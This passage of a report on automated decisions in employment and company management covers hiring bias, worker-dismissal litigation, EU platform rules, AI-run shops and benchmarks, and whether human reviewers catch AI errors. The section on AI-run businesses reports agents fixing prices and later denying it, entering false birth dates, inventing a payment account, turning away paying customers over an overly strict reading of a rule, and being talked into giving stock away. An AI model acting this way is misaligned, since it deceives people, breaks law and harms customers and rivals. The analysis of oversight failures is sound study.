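### How people do without software

Human hiring is also biased. In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large companies. Applicants with distinctively Black names heard back 2.1 percentage points less often than those with distinctively White names. This gap is similar in size to those An and colleagues found, although the two studies measured different stages of hiring.

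People also rate job applicants inconsistently. Huffcutt and colleagues (2013) pooled studies of job interviews and found that when interviewers saw the same applicant separately, their ratings had a correlation of only 0.44, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

But human bias varied greatly between companies in the American experiment. The fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. An applicant ignored by one of those companies could still do well elsewhere. If many companies use the same biased model, she has fewer alternatives, even when the model is no more biased than the average recruiter.

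### The employers' case

Employers can receive hundreds of applications for one job, and applicants now write some of them with AI. A recruiter who has only a minute for each CV does not judge applicants carefully.

The best evidence for automation comes from *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), in which Jabarian and Henkel randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs to an interview with a recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice of the two. AI interviews led to 12% more job offers, 18% more people starting work and 17% more still employed after 30 days. The trial supports using AI to conduct interviews, but it did not test letting AI reject applicants, because human recruiters made all the hiring decisions.

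*Discretion in Hiring* (2018), by Hoffman, Kahn and Li, reports that across 15 companies, managers who overruled a job test more often ended up with workers who left sooner. Critics can reply that length of employment is a convenient proxy for worker quality, and that the study covered low-skilled service jobs. Still, the finding is a good reason to limit recruiters' freedom to ignore a test.

The argument for automating decisions is weaker for dismissals than for hiring. An employer dismisses far fewer workers than it rejects applicants. It also has records of the workers' performance and can ask them for an explanation. Speed matters mainly when somebody may be in danger, as when a stranger seems to be using a taxi driver's account. That could justify blocking the account immediately, but not making the driver wait a week for an answer from a person.

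### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with disabilities, sued Workday in 2023 after more than 100 unsuccessful applications to companies that used its platform. Duffy reports that he once applied at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection at 1:50 a.m. The timing suggests that nobody read the application, but a simple rule set by the employer, such as requiring a certain licence, could have triggered the rejection without AI.

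Workday says its customers make the hiring decisions. One disputed feature compares an applicant's skills with the job posting and rates the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Judge Rita Lin let the case proceed in 2024 because the software had allegedly taken part in hiring decisions by recommending some applicants and rejecting others. The *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) adds that taking part includes more than automatically rejecting people. It allowed other applicants over 40 to join the age claim, and more than 15,000 have.

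The claim alleges disparate impact, meaning that a practice disproportionately harms a group, whether or not anyone intended it. This theory suits cases about software because plaintiffs don't have to prove intent, which software lacks. Private lawsuits have also become more important because President Trump ordered federal agencies in April 2025 to stop using the theory, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*.

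In September 2026 the applicants asked to sue as a class over race, sex, age and disability. On 10 November Workday opposed this and asked Judge Lin to break up the age group. Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of the 15,000, and that applicants described the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not (Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026).

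That comparison relies on the accounts of people who joined a lawsuit, and most job applications fail anyway. It would be important if it came from complete records. The data Workday handed over contains no ages, so the applicants' expert could not test the age claim. An employer that neither records nor estimates a characteristic can't check whether its errors fall on the people who share it.

Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminates.

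### Uber, Ola and the symbolic reviewer

The main European cases concern drivers who lost their accounts. Uber's software looked for fraud using dozens of rules. The company said two employees in Kraków then investigated each case and had to agree before Uber closed an account. In 2021, a district court accepted this as meaningful human involvement, according to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*.

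In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in the cases of three of the four drivers. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* says that Uber had described its procedure but not how its employees had influenced these decisions. There was also no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers. Uber had not shown that the employees' work was much more than "a purely symbolic act", in the words of WageIndicator's *April 2023*. The fourth driver lost this part of the case because Uber had interviewed him before closing his account.

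Under the ruling, the company must prove that its review was real. The Kraków team may have examined every file carefully, but Uber could not show that it had. The court also rejected Uber's argument that trade secrets entitled it to withhold all information about its automated decisions.

On the same day, the court ruled in a case about Ola, another ride-hailing company, whose drivers wanted information about a "fraud probability score", an "earning profile" and the allocation of rides. According to *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), the court largely granted the drivers' requests in both companies' cases. The court also treated allocating work and scoring drivers as automated decisions, so the rulings cover much more than dismissal.

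In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automated decisions made between 2018 and 2022. According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), software suspended drivers over suspected fraud, and suspended or permanently removed drivers with low ratings, without human involvement. The case began with a complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers in France.

Uber denies that it ever automated the permanent removal of a driver, and it has appealed. It told reporters that 126 drivers across Europe lost their accounts because of low ratings in 2021, according to The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* (2026). That figure excludes temporary suspensions, and the authority has not published a total for those. The authority accepts that Uber has since changed its practices.

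An undated Uber advertisement for a *Risk and Compliance Specialist* in Kraków describes manual, case-by-case reviews of accounts as 90% of the workload. So Uber does employ people to review accounts manually, but the advertisement doesn't show how long they spend on a case or how often they clear someone.

### The Platform Work Directive

Under the EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, only a person may restrict, suspend or end a worker's account or contract, or take a decision that does equivalent harm. The rule covers temporary suspensions, so a platform needs somebody on duty to block a suspicious account at night.

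Software may still assign jobs and set pay, subject to these safeguards:

- **Explanation.** Workers can ask a human contact to explain any decision that an automated system took or supported. If the platform suspends them or refuses to pay them, it must give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect.
- **Review.** Workers can ask the platform to reconsider, and it must send a reasoned reply within two weeks.
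- **Oversight.** Platforms must evaluate the effects of their systems at least every two years. The people who oversee them need training and the authority to override decisions, and platforms may not punish them for using it.
- **Data.** Platforms may not process data about workers' emotional state or private conversations, or collect data while they are off duty.

Human oversight means approval before a dismissal, but review after most decisions about pay. This division is sensible because a platform can repay a wrongly reduced fare more easily than it can make up for lost weeks of work. But small pay decisions add up. In the Netherlands, the foundation WIE International is bringing a collective claim, arguing that Uber's automated pay and ride allocation already violate data protection law.

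EU countries had to write the Directive into national law by 2 December 2026. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026). 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026) reports that about ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans, and that Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had adopted parts of the Directive. In late November, Human Rights Watch counted eight countries, including Germany, that had not published a draft. The Commission can take countries that missed the deadline to court.

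Even where the Directive is in force, it covers platforms, not ordinary shops, offices or warehouses. It will also need enforcement. Fairwork (2026), a research project that rates platforms, examined seven in Poland and found an effective appeal process at three. At Uber, Uber Eats, Bolt and Wolt, it found no evidence that workers could reach a person within a reasonable time.

### Bills in American states

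California nearly adopted a similar rule for all employers. In September 2025 its legislature passed SB 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which would have barred employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers. If an employer relied mainly on software, a person would have had to review other evidence, such as personnel files or the worker's output. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in October, calling it too broad. Legislators in New York and Massachusetts have also proposed limits on automated management.

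State and city laws on AI in employment mostly target discrimination. Since October 2026, Connecticut's SB 5 has prevented employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). New York City requires bias audits of some hiring tools, but a state audit in December 2025 found the law weakly enforced. Neither law gives a dismissed worker the right to have a person make the decision.

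### Was the human decision real?

An employer that claims a person decided on a dismissal should be able to produce the following records.

| Question | What to ask for | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| How long did the reviewer spend? | Times at which the reviewer opened and closed the case, and the number of cases that day | 200 cases in an eight-hour day, or 2.4 minutes each |
| What evidence did the reviewer see? | The documents opened, and the worker's own account | Only the software's score, or a decision made before the worker could reply |
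| Could the reviewer disagree? | Written authority to reject a recommendation, and examples of its use | Reviewers must justify disagreeing but not agreeing, or have a target for removals |
| How often does the reviewer disagree? | The share of recommendations rejected, for each reviewer | No rejections in several hundred cases |

If a reviewer has rejected none of 300 recommendations, the true rejection rate is probably below 1%, by the same rule of three that applied to the police searches. That could mean the reviewer approves everything or the software is nearly always right. To find out, the employer can have a second person decide a sample of the same cases without seeing the recommendations. If the second person would keep ten of 100 workers whom the software recommended dismissing, and the first reviewer kept none, the software is effectively making the decisions.

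## Running a company: executive judgement

It is much harder to find out whether an AI system can run a company than whether it can rank CVs. An employer that is unsure about a dismissal can give the same file to a second manager, but a board that closes a factory cannot also keep it open and compare the results.

Executives choose what a company is trying to achieve, such as fast growth or a steady dividend. They weigh interests that have no common unit, such as 400 jobs against lower prices for customers. They often have few precedents, since most chief executives close a plant or buy a rival only a few times. They answer to shareholders, and sometimes to a court, for the result.

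### Why a company's results are weak evidence

The results of a big decision can take years to arrive, and luck affects them a great deal. Suppose that a better chief executive adds 2 percentage points a year to a company's growth, while chance typically moves growth up or down by 30 points. To tell skill from luck, the average advantage should be at least twice its standard error, which after n years is 30 ÷ √n. That requires

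n = (2 × 30 ÷ 2)² = 900 years.

Comparing 900 similar companies for one year would also work if their luck were independent, but nobody has put AI systems in charge of that many companies. Researchers instead test them on very small businesses, where money comes in daily, and in simulations, which can repeat the same year. In both, the researchers have already chosen the goal, which leaves out much of an executive's job.

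### Project Vend

In 2025 Anthropic, with help from Andon Labs, let its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in the company's San Francisco office. The shop was a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The model, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and answered customers in the office chat, while people did the physical work.

The shop lost money. A customer offered $100 for six cans of the soft drink Irn-Bru, which cost $15 online, but Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It sold tungsten cubes for less than they cost because it had quoted prices without any research. For a time it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. It gave a discount to Anthropic's employees, who were nearly all of its customers. When one of them pointed this out, Claudius announced an end to discount codes but offered them again within days. Anthropic blamed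 missing tools, weak memory and the model's training as a helpful assistant.

The second phase used newer models and gave Claudius a customer database and constant access to each item's cost. By December 2025 there were also shops in New York and London, and loss-making weeks had become rare. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) credits much of the improvement to a rule that made Claudius check prices and delivery times before quoting them.

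Adding an AI chief executive, called Seymour Cash, helped less. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled, and Cash approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused. Both agents ran on the same model, so Cash shared many of Claudius's blind spots. Neither objected to a contract fixing the price of onions in advance until an employee told them that a 1958 US law forbids such contracts.

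Claudius could not pay suppliers itself because Anthropic wanted it to check with a person before every purchase. The later profits therefore don't show what it would have earned alone.

Wall Street Journal reporters talked the AI agents running a shop into giving away stock, and the agents, which had started with $1,000, ordered a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. In the newspaper's own account, the agents also accepted forged board documents.

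### A simulated year of vending machines

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives a model $500 to run a simulated vending machine for a year. The model finds suppliers, negotiates by email and sets prices. Some suppliers try to cheat it, and others go out of business. The model's score is its final bank balance, averaged over five runs.

| Model | Average final balance |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 ± $1,074 |
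| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 ± $2,094 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 ± $1,181 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 ± $1,367 |

The gap between Opus 5 and Opus 4.7 is too small to mean much, but models have clearly improved over the long term. Every model failed the original version in late 2024, and Claude Opus 4 passed the human baseline in May 2025, according to *Andon Labs lance Pion*. That baseline is a weak standard because it came from one person.

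The instructions tell the model that only its bank balance counts. In a version where several models compete on the same site, Claude Opus 4.6 organised a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. It also sent rivals to expensive suppliers and later denied doing so. Anthropic adjusted the training of a later model, Opus 4.8, which deceived others less. But competing models were still agreeing on prices in August 2026, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it.

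Price-fixing can lead to prison in the United States, yet the benchmark counts the profits from it as success. If a company gave a capable system the same goal, the system could also fix prices, so the people who set the goal also have to limit how the system may pursue it.

### Real businesses in 2026

Andon Market, a San Francisco shop managed by an AI called Luna, opened in April 2026 with a budget of $100,000. Luna chose the stock, the logo and the two employees, but people signed the lease and helped with permits. SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that Luna failed to schedule anyone for the opening day and had to find an employee at the last minute.

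By September the budget was down to $60,000. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes a reporter who found no other customers and a stock of novelty gifts. He also wrote that people still had to approve Luna's decisions. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports a rent of $7,500 a month, or $37,500 over five months. A human manager might also have lost money with that lease, but would probably have noticed that few people wanted the stock.

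At Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, an AI manager called Mona makes fewer than ten sales on most days. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reports that running the model often costs at least as much as the day's revenue.

In the newest trial, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, the models also chose the business. Three models each started five real companies, and all 15 lost money. Each company had $1,000 and ran for 77 hours from 30 November 2026, according to Faisal's *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (2026).

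| Model | Sales | Average loss per company | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 | Spent little and turned away paying customers because it read a delivery rule too strictly |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 | Sold funeral programmes and building-permit reports, but spent heavily on advertising |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 | Entered false birth dates on forms and promised things it did not yet have |

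A company that spent nothing would have done better than all 15. But three days is too short to judge a business, and many human founders also lose money in their first week. The trial is better evidence of how the models behave. Astra filed 21 requests for human help, while Neon completed tasks that the other models had referred to a person. Neon's independence was less useful than it looked because it included lying on forms.

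### Which failures have lasted

| Failure | Main cause | Do newer models still show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing back cancelled discounts | Memory | In other forms: Luna lost track of its own attendance policy in 2026 |
| Giving stock to reporters | Manipulation by customers | Unclear, because nobody seems to have published a repeat with the newest models |
| Approving too many refunds | Misplaced agreeableness | Less clearly: Neon overpromised, but Astra turned customers away |
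| Selling cubes below cost | Poor planning | Rarely, once the agent had to check costs |
| Opening without staff, stocking things few people buy | Poor planning | Yes, in the shop and apparently the café |
| Inventing a payment account | Making up facts | Neon's false birth dates are similar |
| Fixing prices | Pursuing profit without limits | Yes, in August 2026 |

Better tools and procedures fixed the failures that a checklist can catch. Deciding what to sell has improved less, and no checklist covers it.

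### Comparisons with managers and simple rules

Running a vending machine involves few of the conflicts of running a larger company. *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) simulated a software company for 500 days, starting with $1 million and no customers. The model set prices, bought advertising, funded research and negotiated with large clients. It had to infer customer satisfaction from cancellations, complaints and social media. Mistakes often took weeks to reduce revenue.

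Only Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 finished any run above $1 million. None did as well as a conventional program following fixed rules. Opus 4.8 built up a large customer base, became passive once it had plenty of cash, and lost every customer partway through. The people who wrote the rules presumably knew how the simulator worked, an advantage real executives never have. The models also predate GPT-6, so the newest models may do better.

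*Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (2026) describes another simulation but leaves a comparison with practising executives to future work. Mudassir, Munir and colleagues made such a comparison in *AI Can (Mostly) Outperform Human CEOs* (2024). They had 344 people, including students and senior bank executives, run a simulated car company, and gave the same task to GPT-4o, a model now several generations old. GPT-4o beat the best human players on most measures, including profit. But the simulated board dismissed GPT-4o sooner than it dismissed the best students, because the model responded badly to sudden shocks with few precedents, such as a collapse in demand during a pandemic.

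Executives can also make worse judgements when they use AI only for advice. In *Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (2025), Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders asked more than 300 managers and executives to forecast the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia a month ahead. Some then discussed their forecasts with colleagues, while others consulted ChatGPT. The discussion group became more cautious, while the ChatGPT group became more optimistic and confident and made less accurate revised forecasts. The experiment covered one share over one month, so the result may have depended on which way the price moved. The rise in confidence is more worrying than the difference in accuracy, because a confident executive is less likely to look for other evidence.

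### The case for delegating more

Human executives set a low standard in some respects. Ben-David, Graham and Harvey (2013), in *Managerial Miscalibration*, asked American chief financial officers for a range that they were 80% sure would contain the stock market's return. The ranges contained the actual return only 36% of the time. A system that only widened those ranges would improve many investment plans.

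People are inconsistent too. In *Noise* (2021), Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein describe an insurance company whose executives expected two underwriters pricing the same case to differ by about 10%, but the typical difference was 55%. Software that applies a fixed formula removes this variation, but a language model may not. In *CEO-Bench*, even the strongest models made a profit in only some runs with the same company and instructions.

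AI systems are fast. In the trial with real companies, each model set up and advertised five businesses within 77 hours. Speed is valuable to a retailer that has to reprice 50,000 products overnight, but it matters much less to a company deciding whether to leave a country, since the directors can take a month.

The evidence supports delegating frequent decisions whose results arrive quickly, within limits people have set. There is much less evidence for delegating rare decisions. People's overconfidence in those decisions is a reason to demand better forecasts, but it doesn't show that a model would choose better.

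### Verifiable and open-ended tasks

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. A verifiable task has an answer that somebody can check, such as a mathematical proof or a program that must pass a test. Developers can train a model on millions of problems with checkable answers, but no such collection exists for company strategies. This could explain why models that prove famous theorems still can't run a profitable café.

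Profit is verifiable and scores on the vending simulation keep rising, which is a fair argument for delegation in small businesses. However, a company can count its profit without knowing which decision caused it, and profit does not settle whether the company should have pursued something else. Better models may narrow the gap in planning and forecasting, but people will still disagree about what a company owes its employees.

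A company also needs someone who can be held accountable for its decisions. Luna can't be, because it owns nothing and nobody can sue it or ban it from running another company. Andon Labs signed the lease and employs the staff, so it bears the losses, even though Luna told Sherwood News that it was in effect the shop's chief executive and that success or failure "is on me". A human chief executive may lose their job and reputation, which gives them a reason to be careful that a model doesn't have.

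### What company law requires

In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, every director must be a natural person, meaning a human being. The UK's Companies Act 2006 requires at least one director to be a natural person and allows companies to serve as the others, though Parliament passed legislation in 2015 to restrict this. An AI system cannot be a director in either place, because it is neither a natural person nor a company.

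A company can call a program its chief executive and let it run daily business. Under Delaware law, the board manages the company or directs those who do, so directors may delegate a great deal, but they must still oversee it. Under the *Caremark* decision of 1996 and later cases, directors are liable if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting serious problems, or knowingly ignore its warnings. Shareholders rarely win such claims, but in 2019 Delaware's Supreme Court let one proceed against directors of the ice-cream maker Blue Bell, whose products had caused a fatal listeria outbreak. The board had no committee or regular process for monitoring food safety. A board that let an AI system run a factory and never asked for reports of its errors would risk a similar claim.

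Delaware also protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers, employees and carefully chosen experts. The statute describes these experts as persons, so it is unclear whether it covers advice directly from software. Directors would be safer if an officer examined the advice and presented it under her own name. They would still have to consider it properly, since approving a model's recommendation hastily would be no better than approving a person's. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the court found directors grossly negligent for approving the sale of their company after a 20-minute oral presentation, without reading the agreement.

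British directors must exercise independent judgement and reasonable care. After the trader Nick Leeson bankrupted Barings Bank in 1995, a court held that directors may delegate tasks but must continue to supervise whoever performs them. To do this, directors need to know enough to recognise when something has gone wrong. The same principle would presumably apply to tasks delegated to software.

### Closing a plant

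Suppose that a British manufacturer is considering closing a plant with 400 employees. The plant loses £5 million a year, and closing it would cost £18 million. If demand recovers, the plant would instead earn £3 million a year. Over ten years, ignoring interest, closure would leave the company £32 million better off if demand stays low and £48 million worse off if it recovers. With r as the probability of recovery, the expected gain from closing, in millions of pounds, is

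32 × (1 − r) − 48 × r = 32 − 80r.

Closing pays on average if r is below 40%. The system estimates r at 30%, so the expected gain is £8 million, or £20,000 per job.

The directors should first ask where the 30% came from, because an estimate of 45% would reverse the result. Then they have to decide whether £20,000 is enough to justify ending a job. The system can calculate that figure, but it can't determine from the data what a job ought to be worth. UK law also limits the directors' choice, because they must promote the company's success for its shareholders while having regard to employees and the local community. They would therefore need to explain how keeping the plant serves the company.

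| Stage | What the system may do | What people must do |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Forecast demand, costs and redundancy payments, with ranges | Managers check the data, and directors question the assumptions |
| Recommend | Compare closing the plant with selling it or cutting a shift | The board sets the goal, decides which options are acceptable and chooses one |
| Carry out | Move orders to other plants, draft letters and track payments | Managers consult staff and approve each dismissal, and the board approves the sale of the site |

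The board's first vote can only approve a proposal, because consultation must come before any dismissals. An employer that plans 100 or more redundancies at one site within 90 days must begin consulting employees' representatives at least 45 days before the first dismissal, including on ways to avoid job losses. The system should therefore not send dismissal letters right after the vote. During the consultation, it can move a few of the affected plant's orders to another plant, because managers can move them back, but it should not cancel the affected plant's supply contracts or sell its machines.

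## Testing whether a human override works

A manager who can reject a system's recommendations will stop some of its mistakes, but will also reject some recommendations that were right. Whether the override improves decisions depends on three numbers:

- p, the share of the system's outputs that are wrong
- d, the share of those errors that the reviewer catches and corrects
- w, the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overturns

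The error rate after review is

p(1 − d) + (1 − p)w.

The first term counts the errors the reviewer misses, and the second counts the errors the reviewer adds. In Austin, a Waymo correctly stopped for a school bus, and the remote agent added an error by telling it that the bus's signals were off.

Suppose that a reviewer catches half of the system's errors and wrongly overturns 2% of its correct outputs.

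| System's error rate | Errors the reviewer misses | Errors the reviewer adds | Error rate after review | Share of overrides that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10.0% | 1.6% | 11.6% | 86% |
| 10% | 5.0% | 1.8% | 6.8% | 74% |
| 5% | 2.5% | 1.9% | 4.4% | 57% |
| 2% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 3.0% | 34% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 2.0% | 2.5% | 20% |

The reviewer is equally good in every row, but a better system leaves her fewer errors to catch and more correct outputs to spoil. Review reduces the number of errors only if p is above w ÷ (w + d), which is 3.8% here. If an organisation introduces review for a weak system, a few software updates may improve the system enough that the same reviewers make its decisions worse. The organisation can check for this with the share of overrides that are right, shown in the last column. When that share is below half, review adds more errors than it removes.

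The formula treats all errors as equally bad. At a 2% error rate, this reviewer adds about two errors for each one she catches, so review is still worthwhile if the errors she catches do more than twice as much harm as those she adds. A pharmacist who checks a program's prescriptions may stop a tenfold overdose, while a wrong override may only make a patient wait an hour while the pharmacist phones the doctor. But if the pharmacist mostly catches misspelt names and sometimes stops a patient's insulin by mistake, review does more harm than good. An organisation therefore has to measure d separately for the most serious errors. It can also limit the harm from wrong overrides by letting reviewers hold a case but not reverse the decision.

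### What experiments have measured

On average, people and AI together do worse than the better of the two alone, but the result depends on the task. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments. It found a loss of 0.27 standard deviations when the task was choosing between fixed options, and a gain of 0.19 on tasks such as writing text, though that gain may be due to chance.

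Results varied widely around these averages, even within one of the experiments. The AI was right 73% of the time when spotting fake hotel reviews, compared with 55% for people alone and 69% for people with the AI. The AI was also right 73% of the time when classifying pictures of birds, but people alone scored 81% and people with the AI scored 90%.

The override formula shows that people used the two systems differently. They must have overturned at least 5.5% of the AI's correct answers for the hotel score to fall to 69%, and corrected at least 63% of its mistakes for the bird score to rise to 90%.

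In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) asked 554 people recruited online to estimate the risk that defendants would be rearrested or miss a court date if a judge released them before trial. Each participant assessed 25 real defendants whom judges had released, so the outcomes were known. The false positive rate was 17.7% for people working alone, 14.8% for people who saw a computer's risk score, and 10.1% for the score alone. Fewer than a quarter of the people who saw the score made better predictions than it did, and the more confident participants did worse.

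Overrides also differed by race. Participants raised their estimate above the score for 30% of Black defendants and 22% of White ones. They seem to have reacted partly to previous arrests and convictions, which were more common among the Black defendants and already counted in the score. A reviewer can therefore add bias to a system's output without meaning to consider race.

These participants were not judges, but judges overrule risk scores too. In 2011, Kentucky began requiring judges to consider a score, which recommended release without bail money for 90% of defendants. The share released this way rose only slightly, to 35%, and then fell back. It is hard to know how many of those overrides were mistakes, because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released.

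Professional expertise helps, but less than one might hope. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them. The researchers made 12 of the next 40 wrong, an error rate of 30%. The results give d and w directly, and the last column applies the override formula to that error rate.

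| Radiologists' experience | Wrong suggestions corrected (d) | Correct suggestions spoiled (w) | Error rate after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 19.8% | 20.3% | 38% |
| Moderate | 24.8% | 18.7% | 36% |
| Extensive | 45.5% | 17.7% | 29% |

Only the most experienced group did better than the suggestions alone, and only by about one percentage point. These rates don't carry over directly to a clinic. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, points out that the AI was simulated. The rating scale also has several steps, so some wrong ratings might not have changed what happened to the patient.

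### Why reviewers miss errors

One cause is automation bias, which psychologists first studied in aviation. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students monitor gauges in a simple flight simulator. When an automated aid failed to announce an event, students using it noticed the event 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without the aid. Many also followed the aid's wrong instructions when working gauges contradicted them.

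In a 2025 study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine doctors read the same 20 cases with and without AI. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers gave a clean result in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 both times. That is encouraging for experts, but each group had so few readers that the result may not apply to other experienced doctors.

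Errors are also harder to catch when they are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers search cluttered pictures for a tool, a task similar to screening luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Constant reliability can also make errors harder to catch. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) found that people monitoring a simulated cockpit detected about 82% of automation failures when the system's reliability varied, but only about 33% when it was constant. So d probably falls as p falls, and an improving system may reach the point where review does harm sooner than the first table suggests.

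Attention also declines during a shift. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for two hours and report when it made a double jump. They missed about 16% of these in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each later half-hour.

Time pressure encourages reviewers to agree with an AI, because approving an output takes one click, while rejecting it means finding out what is wrong. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review on medical education, reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. This matters for AI agents, whose work can take much longer to check than a single label. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw an agent that wrote code. Its work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes silently defective. Participants often missed the silent defects but felt highly confident.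 Some ran only generic checks that could not reveal the defect, and others saw evidence of it but misread it.

Better displays may not solve this. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a new interface for checking the steps of an agent that operates a computer. The interface made users more confident in their decisions but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy.

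Reviewers may also lose the skill they need. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In procedures without AI, the doctors found a precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the clinics adopted it and 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomised, so differences between the patients could explain some of the fall.

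Finally, a reviewer often has no more information than the system had. The participants in Green and Chen's experiment saw the five facts that went into the score plus the defendant's race and sex, so they had little legitimate reason to disagree with the score. Police officers who confirm a false face match similarly look at the same two faces that the software compared.

Some reviewers make the opposite mistake and ignore good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. Doctors with access to a language model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that may be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without access.

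### False security and misplaced blame

Laws and official guidance often treat human review as a safeguard without evidence that it works. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such documents and concluded that people cannot reliably perform the oversight these documents require. For example, officers in London who oversaw live face recognition believed its matches were correct roughly three times as often as they actually were. Green adds that training and explicit instructions to verify a system's output do not eliminate automation bias.

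Green's second argument is that ineffective review makes a flawed system look acceptable. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consider a risk score in sentencing despite doubts about its accuracy and fairness, partly because judges had discretion to disregard it. Green replies that a court that would allow a score only with a judge's discretion needs evidence that discretion corrects the score's faults. Officials can also promote an algorithm's strengths, then point to the human reviewer to play down its role when it is criticized. Austria's employment service praised an algorithm as objective and precise, but described it as merely a "second opinion" when critics pointed out its limits.

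When something goes wrong, the reviewer may take the blame despite having had little control. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human operator to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, except that the operator, by taking the blame, protects the technology and the company behind it. The Tempe crash fits this description only partly. The operator was the only person convicted, but she had been looking at her phone instead of the road.

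Green wants agencies to publish evidence that an algorithm is suitable and that the proposed human review works, and to obtain public approval, before they use the algorithm. He doesn't conclude that governments should let algorithms decide alone. His requirements would slow adoption, and some agencies might keep relying on human decisions that are worse than the algorithm's. But they would put the burden of proof on the people who chose the system, which seems fair because those people can run the tests and the frontline reviewer usually can't.

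### When reviewers help

Green himself cites the best counterexample to his first argument. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call staff decide which reports of child neglect to investigate, and a technical fault made the county's screening tool display wrong risk scores for some families. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones. Staff could check a score against the caller's allegation, which the tool did not use, and against the family's records, which they could look up themselves.

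Reviewers are also more useful when they are better than the system at the task, as with the bird pictures, but a newer model may outperform them. Information that the system lacks gives them a more lasting advantage. A manager who knows that an employee was caring for a dying parent can correct a performance score, however good the software is at analysing attendance records.

Organisations can also divide the work instead of having a person repeat it. Only 3 of the 106 experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues examined assigned people and AI separate parts of a task in advance. The average gain in these was 0.22 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. The Swedish breast-screening trial, in which software selected the mammograms that needed a second radiologist, is stronger evidence that a well-designed combination of people and AI can work.

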